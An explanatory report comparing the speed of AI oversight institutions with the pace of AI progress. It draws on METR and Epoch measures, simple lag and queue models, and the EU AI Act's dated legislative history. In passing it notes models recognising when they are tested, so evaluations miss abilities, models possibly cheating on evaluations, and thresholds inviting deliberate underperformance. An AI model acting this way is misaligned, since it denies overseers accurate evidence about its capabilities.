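# How fast oversight institutions learn compared with AI progress

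## What institutional learning is and what it is measured against

Regulators, standards bodies, courts, and AI companies' own safety teams oversee advanced AI systems. Each needs time to notice what a new model can do, understand it, decide on a response, and change its practice, and the models change in the meantime. Whether oversight can keep up depends on how those delays compare with the pace of AI progress. Researchers can estimate both, but only roughly.

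On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence for the EU. The proposal sorted AI systems by the purpose their makers intended, so software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk while a spam filter did not. It had no category for general-purpose AI models, the Act's later term for models that can perform many different tasks. Nineteen months later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could draft a contract, debug a program or explain a blood test. It had no single intended purpose by which the law could classify it. Lawmakers learned, and added rules for such models before they adopted the Act in 2024. It is harder to say how long such learning takes, which steps take up the time, and how far the technology advances in the meantime.

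### Learning and its four lags

Institutional learning means a change in an institution's practice made in response to new evidence about AI systems. An agency that publishes a discussion paper has not learned in this sense if its inspectors work as they did before, and neither has a minister who quickly bans a chatbot after a bad headline without any evidence. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an essay on robots that run on general AI models, draws a similar line. It holds that a lag ends when a legal obligation changes, not when officials make public statements or hold early consultations. It also accepts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a response. Under the definition used here, a review is still part of the delay, because nobody has to do anything differently while it runs.

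The total lag is the time from a model release or an incident to a changed practice in force. It has four parts:

total lag = detection lag + assessment lag + decision lag + implementation lag

The detection lag is the time between a relevant event and the institution learning of it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network in March and the responsible agency hears of it in June, the detection lag is three months. The assessment lag runs from then until the institution understands the event well enough to judge it, including any wait for access to the model or its records. Even for specialists with access, one standard evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from the nonprofit METR. The test runs themselves should take about a day. The remaining time goes to setting up access,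 restarting broken runs and checking whether the model cheated. The decision lag runs from understanding to a formal decision. If a judge has heard the experts by January and rules in May, that lag is four months. The implementation lag runs from the decision to the day it takes effect. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, but according to Liu, its requirements for one group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

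Institutions do not always go through these steps in order. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies acted before they fully understood the risk, which avoided part of the assessment lag but meant guarding against a danger that may not exist. A short lag can also mislead because, as Liu points out, authorities may respond promptly to every deployment they can see while only a small share of deployments is reported.

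Each institution updates in a different way. Regulators, and the lawmakers who give them their powers, make and enforce binding rules, and they update by adding or amending a rule. Standards bodies, where engineers and company delegates write technical specifications, update by revising a standard that people then use. Courts settle disputes one at a time on the facts the parties bring, and they update through rulings that other courts follow, which can change the practice of a whole industry. Company safety teams test models and set safeguards under a safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. They update by revising the framework, provided the testing or the safeguards change with it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but the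 count doesn't show whether testing or safeguards changed. Government testing centres are somewhat different because they may lack the power to make rules. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, examines advanced models but has no regulatory power, so someone else has to act on its findings before any rule changes.

### The pacing problem

The best-known form of the worry about slow oversight is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In terms of lags, detection and assessment are hardest when decision and implementation would be easiest.

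*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes four legal problems that a new technology can cause. The technology may call for a new rule to restrict or encourage it; people may be unsure how an old rule applies to it; an old rule may cover too much or too little; or an old rule may no longer serve a purpose. Only the first clearly needs a new law, and courts can often deal with the second. Existing law may therefore cover a technology that has no statute specific to it, and a long interval between an invention and a statute about it does not prove that the law had fallen behind.

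The term "pacing problem" refers to technology changing faster than the rules that govern it. It spread with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 volume edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant argued there that many laws assume a technology will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

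The two ideas point to different remedies. Faster procedures should help if the problem is slowness, but if the problem is ignorance, an institution that hurries may make its mistakes sooner. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma to Collingridge's for AI, the "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Shortening the assessment lag eases both slowness and ignorance, but shortening only the decision lag does not reduce ignorance.

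### How fast AI is changing

Whether eleven months is a long time for a regulator depends on what AI developers do in that time. No single number is enough to measure that, and the common measures give somewhat different results.

METR's task time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. METR hires skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, over a hundred in all, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

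p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon: at t = h the chance is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That does not mean it could work alone for that long, and it does not mean it could do half of everything a person does in two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the remainder. The human times also come from people with no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is what a new hire could do in two hours.

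From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it now doubles about twice as fast. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the resulting doubling time is 3.6 months and that the best models now complete tasks that take a human about a work week. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. The measurement of AI progress also lags, since METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old tasks.

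The trend is based mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did poorly when METR tested them on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

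Naam's larger number should be treated with caution because it is extrapolated from index scores, not measured by METR. If the ratio were constant, the doubling time would also be the same for real work as for the benchmark. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail by roughly 18 months. But Naam also finds the ratio growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months at one company is weak evidence, but if the pattern lasts, a doubling time of 3.6 months overstates how quickly AI is changing ordinary work.

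A second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, covers a wider range of tests by combining many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one scale. Models eventually solve nearly all of any single benchmark, but a combined scale can still distinguish them after that. The index's units are arbitrary; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. The corresponding line for models that predate "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, rises 6 points a year. A straight line on this index is compatible with a steadily doubling time horizon, because Epoch AI compares the index with the logarithm of the horizon, which also rises in a straight line.

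Epoch's line, extended to 12 November 2026, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index that month, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the record at 174. That is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. It may be the start of a faster trend or just a good month. Scores also shift a little as Epoch adds results. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The same analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The gap between its mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months' progress.

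Both measures depend largely on models that companies have released, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent with Anthropic's internal data. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

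Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone would suggest a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise the old rate of progress, but the scores of unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that. A regulator who sees only released models may therefore be late to detect that progress has sped up.

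Release frequency is the crudest measure and perhaps the one that affects testers most. The list of scored models that Epoch AI published with its trend line has 60 released in 2025 and 58 released in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of more than 90 a year. Anthropic released seven of them between 5 February and 24 July 2026, an average of one every four weeks. The list includes small variants (GPT-5.6 has three entries) and omits some important models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR published a result in May.

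None of these numbers measures how dangerous a model is. That depends on which abilities have grown, who can use them and what safeguards are in place, and an average over benchmarks includes none of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its finding about Anthropic's pace, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two index leaders, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

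The measures can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. The measures are better suited to estimating how soon an institution's evidence will be out of date. The 13 record-setting models on Epoch's list arrived 53 days apart on average, so after about that long, a finding about the most capable public model no longer described the most capable one.

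## Formal models of delay: when does a gap grow?

Whether a fast technology keeps pulling further ahead of slow institutions depends on a few quantities. Simple models can show which quantities would make the gap grow, and so which delays are worth measuring. They cannot show how long real institutions take, because they use assumed numbers.

### The lag ratio

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every T months, so that its value at time t is C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/T). The rules in force reflect models that are L months old, from a time when the value was C(t − L). Dividing the first value by the second gives the ratio R between today's models and the ones the drafters had in mind:

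R = C(t) / C(t − L) = 2^(L/T)

| Age of the models behind the rules (L) | R if T = 4 months | R if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 36 months | 512 | 35 |

The seven-month doubling time is METR's estimate for 2019 to early 2025, and the four-month doubling time is slightly longer than its latest estimate. The ratio grows exponentially with the lag, so tripling the lag from 12 to 36 months cubes the ratio.

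The ratio doesn't depend on the date t, so it stays constant as long as the lag and the doubling time T do. A regulator who is a year behind when T is four months faces models eight times as capable as expected, in both 2026 and 2030. An article in Lawfare compares the seven-month doubling time with the slow pace of law. Together these imply a large ratio, but the ratio grows only if progress accelerates or lags lengthen. When T falls from seven months to four, a regulator with a 12-month lag must cut that lag to just under seven months to keep the ratio at 3.3.

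The total lag is L on the day a rule takes effect, and it grows by a month every month until the rule is revised. If an institution issues a revision every two years and each revision takes a year to come into force, the models its rules are based on are between 12 and 36 months old. With T = 7, the ratio climbs from 3.3 to 35 and drops back to 3.3 when the next revision takes effect. If a statute is never amended, the ratio keeps climbing.

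Whether the gap grows also depends on the scale used to measure it. With a lag of 12 months and a doubling time of 4 months (T = 4), when the best models have a time horizon of 16 hours, the rules reflect models with a horizon of 2 hours, a gap of 14 hours. A year later the horizons are 128 and 16 hours, so the gap has grown to 112 hours, but the ratio is still eight. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rises linearly by 14 points a year, so the gap stays constant if the lag does, at about 1 point for a lag of one month, 14 for one year and 42 for three years.

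None of these gaps is the single correct measure, and none shows whether the rules are good enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI control could fail, defines the gap's growth as the growth of AI capability minus the growth of the capability to control it. The paper warns that this equation follows from its notation, which assumes a common scale for both, and is not evidence that AI is outpacing control. A gap may widen for some time and still be within a safe margin, or it may already be too wide even if it stays constant.

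There is some evidence that AI progress has accelerated. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three measures, including Epoch's own index, and for those the best fit was a separate, steeper line for reasoning models. There was no acceleration on the fourth, a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools.

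A single change of slope makes the gap grow only for a while. If the index goes from rising 6 points a year to rising 14, the gap for a regulator with a one-year lag widens from 6 points to 14 over the following year and then stays there. If the curve kept bending upwards, the gap would keep widening. Several such curves fitted nearly as well as the single change of slope, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The three accelerating measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics. METR had found that, for models up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted its time horizons better than a curve that shoots up towards a fixed date.

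### Backlogs

A lag can also lengthen because work piles up. Suppose an office receives an average of a reviews a month and can complete m. In the simplest queue model, reviews arrive at random, vary randomly in length, and go through one at a time. The mean time from arrival to completion, in months, is then

W = 1 / (m − a)

If an institution can complete 10 reviews a month, the mean delay is half a month with 8 arrivals a month and two months with 9.5, so less than a fifth more work quadruples the delay. At 9.5 arrivals, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the delay by two thirds. Real reviews don't follow the model's assumptions exactly, but as long as arrivals are irregular, delay rises steeply near full capacity.

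Once a exceeds m, the backlog grows without limit. If 12 reviews arrive each month and capacity is 10, the backlog grows by two a month. After two years, 48 reviews are waiting, and a new one waits nearly five months. The lag keeps growing even though reviewers work as fast as before, and the ratio R grows with it even if AI progress is steady.

The growing number of AI models has a similar effect. An office that could review 9 models a month and tried to review every one on Epoch's list would have a mean delay of about a week at the 2025 average of 5 releases a month. At the 2026 rate of nearly 8, the mean delay would be more than three weeks.

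When cases pass through several steps in sequence, the delays add up. Suppose 8 cases a month go through a testing team that can handle 10 and then a decision-making board that can handle 8.5. Testing takes half a month on average, and the board takes two months. Doubling the testing team's capacity saves less than two weeks, while raising the board's capacity to 10 saves six weeks. Adding evaluators therefore does little to speed up an institution whose bottleneck is decision-making.

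*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors cause heavy losses, concludes that an institution can bound its backlog only by controlling what enters the queue. Each submitter gets an allowance, and exceeding it has a cost that the institution can raise when the load is too high, as a city might with a congestion charge. Submitters who exceed the allowance must also go through an identity check, and if too many need one, a second queue forms there. For an AI regulator, controlling admission would mean either leaving some models unreviewed or making developers wait.

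### Over-correction

When evidence is noisy, an institution that reacts quickly is partly reacting to the noise. Suppose an agency gets a monthly test score for some dangerous ability, equal to the true level plus a random error, and each month moves its safeguards a fraction w of the way towards the level that the latest score calls for. If w = 1, it follows every score completely. It imposes strict safeguards after an unusually high score, then loosens them a month later, because the next score is probably closer to normal whatever the agency did.

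With w = 1/5, averaging cuts the random error in the safeguards to a third of the error in a single score, since the ratio of their standard deviations is √(w/(2 − w)). But averaging also adds delay. If the true level rises steadily, the safeguards trail it by (1 − w)/w months, which is four months here, or a factor of two if the level doubles every four months. More accurate tests would let the agency shorten this delay by using a larger w, without increasing the random error.

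Accurate evidence causes over-correction too if it is old. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population in which some people break the rules and an institution punishes them according to how many were doing so some time ago. By the time it cracks down, many have already stopped. It later sees the improvement and relaxes, and violations return. The swings die out if the delay is below a critical value,

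Δc = π / (2k · b · x*(1 − x*) · (1 − b/C))

where b is the net benefit of breaking the rules, C the cost of being punished, x* the share of rule-breakers at which the system would settle, and k the sharpness of the institution's response. A large k means that it switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment. If the other quantities stay the same, doubling k halves the delay that the system can tolerate. Above the critical delay the swings persist, though they remain bounded.

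Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network. When agents took immediate advantage of any relaxation in enforcement, the simulation was stable if the institution responded without delay, but 96% of runs went into large swings if the delay was eight steps or more. When agents learned from past punishments, 66% of runs did so at a delay of 20 steps, and when agents never changed their behaviour, none did. Itkin calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and it applies only where people adjust to enforcement. It would apply to a company that times its releases by how strict the regulator seems, but not to a capability trend that continues regardless of enforcement. Where it applies, an institution that hears of problems late should respond gradually, and should respond more sharply only after it has found a way to hear of them sooner.

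### What a rule refers to

Institutions can also write rules that need fewer updates. A rule about an outcome, such as a ban on models helping novices make nerve agents, still applies when developers change how they build models. A rule that names a technique or an amount of computing power needs an update whenever the link between that input and the danger changes. If techniques change every two years, a rule about technique needs about five updates in a decade. If each update takes three years, the rule always targets an earlier technique.

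*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) describes how this happened to compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lawmakers chose these numbers when developers made models more capable mainly through pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Developers then found that they could also improve results by letting a model reason for longer while it answers, and a threshold for training compute may not count that extra computation. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, but Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter most in practice because it gives an office with scarce resources a definite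 cutoff.

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht sees the thresholds as the Act's second such miss, after the original proposal failed to anticipate models like ChatGPT. A fixed threshold can also add many models to the office's review queue. If the compute behind a typical model doubled every six months, such a model would go from a tenth of the threshold to above it within 20 months.

The drawback of outcome rules is that someone has to measure the outcome. Leicht considers rules that would take effect only once models reach a stated level of ability, and doubts that current tests are good enough for them. Companies may be unsure when a vaguely worded rule applies, but a precise threshold gives a developer a reason to make its model underperform on the test. Leicht prefers reporting duties and whistleblower protection, which work whatever technique developers use, but considers them too small for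 the problem. Outcome rules probably reduce the number of formal decisions, but they also move much of the work into the assessment lag, where it may be no quicker.

### The value of waiting

Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that a long lag can be beneficial. The argument comes from finance, where a "real option" is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that delays building a factory can first see how the market develops, and that flexibility is worth money. Similarly, a regulator that acts now gives up the chance to write a better rule later with more information. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, since US agencies already have consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 AI-relevant federal documents.

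A small calculation shows when this works. Let p be the probability that a technology is dangerous. Let K be the cost of an early rule if the technology turns out to be safe, D the irreversible damage done during the wait if it turns out to be dangerous, and r the probability that the wait settles the question. If an early rule would have prevented the damage, waiting pays when

r(1 − p)K > pD

If p = 0.1 and waiting is certain to settle the question, waiting is better as long as D is less than nine times K. If waiting has only a one-in-three chance of settling it, the limit falls to three times K. Rinehart is right when regulators can undo most of the harm, because D is then small, but when they can't, D may be far larger than the cost of any rule.

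The comparison with finance also holds only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should time their adoption of AI, notes that a delay is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful later decision. Irreversible harm removes the bound on the downside. A long total lag weakens the right to act later. If a regulator waits for proof of danger and then needs three years to make a rule, models at T = 4 will by then be 512 times as capable as the ones that provided the proof. Rinehart argues that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detection helps only if there is still time to respond.

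*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses the claim that governments should postpone regulating AI's existential risks until they know more, and contrasts it with a principle from international law. Under the Rio Declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Governments can still disagree about whether a particular measure is cost-effective.

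*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a more exact version of the dispute, drawn from climate economics. In this exercise, a planner can cut emissions now or first wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but a large enough penalty for irreversible damage makes it best to act at once. For AI, the equivalent comparison is between the assessment lag and the doubling time. Doubling times are currently a few months, so the case for waiting is much weaker than it would be for a slow-moving technology.

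### Faster institutions or slower deployment

Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) names two ways to deal with the problem: speed up oversight, or slow down the development or deployment of the technology. In the lag formula, the first reduces L and the second raises T. If L is 12 months and T is 4 months, the ratio is eight. A government could bring it down to two by cutting the lag to 4 months or by raising the doubling time to 12 months.

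The essay focuses on faster oversight as the less controversial option. One method is to let the European Commission amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses without the full legislative procedure. This shortens the decision lag but somewhat reduces democratic legitimacy, although Parliament and the Council can still object.

A company can delay deployment without slowing development. If it holds back a finished model for two months while government testers examine it, T stays the same but the effective lag for public models falls by two months. At T = 4, this reduces a ratio of eight to 5.7. The delay does not reduce the lag for models that the company already uses internally.

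Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use the option argument to support going slowly. In their model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and scaling cannot be reversed, so going slowly keeps open the option of stopping. The regulator caps how far a company may scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Rinehart agrees with them that flexibility is valuable but disagrees about whether a bad rule or a bad deployment is harder to undo.

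The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, and it does not specify what the cap should limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a government pacing development can fix either the acceptable risk or the completion date, but cannot know what the other will be, because nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that rival countries can sustain a slowdown only for a limited time. In an illustrative example, the leading country pauses, and a follower six months behind would initially need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so two years in, catching up would take only 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as that time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the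 countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The numbers depend on assumed payoffs and an assumed rate of progress, but in this model a pause lasts only as long as someone can detect a violation and respond in time. Institutions would therefore still need to act quickly if AI slowed down.

### Lag indicators

Using any of these models requires dated events. Liu proposes several indicators for robots that would also work for other AI systems. Reporting latency is the time between a deployment and its report, which corresponds to the detection lag. Response time runs from a verified signal to a regulatory response. A third indicator tracks how long support takes to reach affected workers. One could add guidance lag, the time between adopting a rule and telling companies how to follow it, which is part of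 the implementation lag.

A slow institution can still score well on these indicators. Response time is counted from when officials verify a signal, so an agency that takes a year to verify a signal and a month to respond has a response time of one month. Averages over finished cases are also misleading. If an agency resolved three incidents after two, three and four months, and two others are still open after twenty, the average for finished cases is three months because it excludes the two slowest. Counting the open cases at their current age raises the average to almost ten months, which is still too low because those cases will take longer than twenty months to resolve.

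Figures such as "institutions adapt at 10–30% a year" also circulate in debates about AI, but they aren't based on any measurement. A growth rate requires a measurable quantity, and nobody has defined a unit of institutional adaptation, let alone one on the same scale as AI capability. The comparison is also circular, because assuming that institutions grow at a slower percentage rate guarantees a widening gap. If capability doubles every four months and institutions improve by 10–30% a year, the ratio between the two grows six- to sevenfold every year, whereas it stays the same if institutions trail capability by a constant length of time.

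## Lawmakers and regulators: the dated record

EU institutions publish a date for every formal step of a law, so the history of the AI Act shows fairly precisely how long rule-making takes. These dates record only changes to legal texts. Companies and inspectors may change their practice earlier, later or not at all, and finding out which requires other evidence.

### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

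The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, where national governments vote, and the directly elected Parliament then had to agree on a text. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*) and Parliament on 14 June 2023 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024). The Council's *Timeline* dates their political agreement to 9 December 2023 and final approval to 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025, and many of the remaining rules from 2 August 2026.

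A voluntary Code of Practice explains how model providers can meet their duties. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code (*European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). That was 69 days late and left providers 23 days before the duties began.

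The Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 for new models, and will gain it a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began. A model from July 2025 will be two years old before anyone can penalise its provider under these rules. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

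If the clock starts with the release of ChatGPT, the rules on general-purpose AI models divide into the four lags roughly as follows:

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | Within days | Close to zero |
| Assessment | Early December 2022 | Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | 6½ months |
| Decision | 14 June 2023 | Council's final approval, 21 May 2024 | 11 months |
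| Implementation | 21 May 2024 | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | 14 months |

The total lag is 32 months, or 44 if counted until the Commission could enforce the duties. Implementation is the longest part either way. Negotiators had settled the substance by December 2023, so the evidence behind the text was almost 32 months old on the first day of enforcement. At METR's earlier doubling time of seven months, the length of tasks the best models could complete would have grown about 23-fold over that period.

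The split between assessment and decision involves some judgement, because Parliament's position was partly an analysis of the technology and partly an opening bid. The starting date is also debatable. The Council's position came out six days after ChatGPT and already contained provisions on general-purpose AI, a subject that had first appeared in a Council draft in November 2021, so some officials had evidently noticed such systems before the public did. The total lag is 62 months if counted from June 2020, when OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-3. ChatGPT's main effect was probably to make lawmakers ask for more rules, since Parliament's position of June 2023 added separate duties for "foundation models", its term for the models behind such chatbots.

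### The Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. The amendment postpones the rules for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply.

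The recitals (the stated reasons) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in establishing national authorities. Without it, companies would have had to comply before anyone had told them how, or whom to ask. The postponement was a response to evidence about the institutions' own readiness, not about AI systems, so it does not count as institutional learning.

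Stand-alone systems get 16 extra months, or four doublings at a doubling time of four months. The delay will probably outdate the rules less than four doublings suggests, because they refer to uses and not to techniques. The more lasting problem is an exemption for older systems. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A later date therefore exempts more systems.

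The Omnibus set later dates and introduced a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, and the recitals cite the widespread use of "nudification" apps since lawmakers adopted the Act. New evidence about AI systems thus led to a binding rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In that view Brussels mainly gained time. That is a fair description of the new dates, but it leaves out the ban.

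How long the EU ban took depends on when one starts counting. In the last days of 2025, users of X began flooding the site with sexualised images they had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban took effect about 11 months later, which is very quick for EU law. But an app called DeepNude was already producing fake nudes from photographs of women in June 2019, almost seven and a half years before the ban took effect. A legislative record contains the dates of proposals and votes, but whoever measures the delay has to choose the event that the law was responding to.

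### Which steps take the time

The two laws went through the same procedure, so their stages can be compared directly.

| Stage | AI Act (days) | Omnibus (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal until both institutions had a position | 784 | 127 |
| Positions to political agreement | 178 | 42 |
| Agreement to final approval | 164 | 53 |
| Final approval to entry into force | 72 | 28 |
| Total | 1,198 | 250 |

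In both cases, at least half the time passed before Parliament and the Council began negotiating the final text, because each first needed a majority for its own version. Without this stage, the text would come from the Commission, which voters don't elect directly. The stage can also improve a law, as the addition of the general-purpose rules shows.

Other bodies comment during the same stage. National parliaments receive the draft and can object that a matter should stay with the member states. Committees representing employers, unions and regions give opinions, as do data protection authorities, whose joint opinion on the Omnibus came on 20 January 2026, two months after the proposal. The consultations and negotiations can change the outcome. According to the Council's timeline, the final deal reinstated two safeguards that the Commission had proposed to drop or weaken: a duty to register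 systems whose providers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules, and a "strict necessity" test for processing sensitive personal data to correct bias.

The stages after the political agreement took 236 days for the AI Act and 81 for the Omnibus. During these stages, lawyers and translators check that all 24 legally binding language versions have the same meaning, and both institutions vote on the checked text. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* (2026) gives Parliament's vote on the Omnibus as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Lawmakers also shortened the wait between publication and entry into force, which gives people time to read a law before it binds them, from the usual 20 days to three.

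The Omnibus took about a fifth as long as the AI Act, but it amended an existing law and had to pass before 2 August, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. The comparison therefore does not show that the EU could have written the original Act in eight months, though it suggests that much of the decision lag depends more on political priority, which can change quickly, than on the minimum time the formal steps need.

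### Who is there to enforce the rules

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, but national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks systems on the market, and a notifying authority approves the private bodies that assess some systems before they are sold or used. One authority in each country serves as the single point of contact for the public and other governments.

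Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's public list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries by March 2026. Three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still awaited final adoption at home, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a late government, but these procedures are also slow.

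The list also undercounts the countries that have named their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act country by country, found that by 17 June 2026 nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had done part of the work and six had named nobody. Its nine include Denmark, whose law took effect on the day of the deadline, and Finland, whose law followed in January 2026. Neither was on the Commission's list. Latvia was, although the institute counts its arrangements as incomplete. On either count, most countries were more than ten months late.

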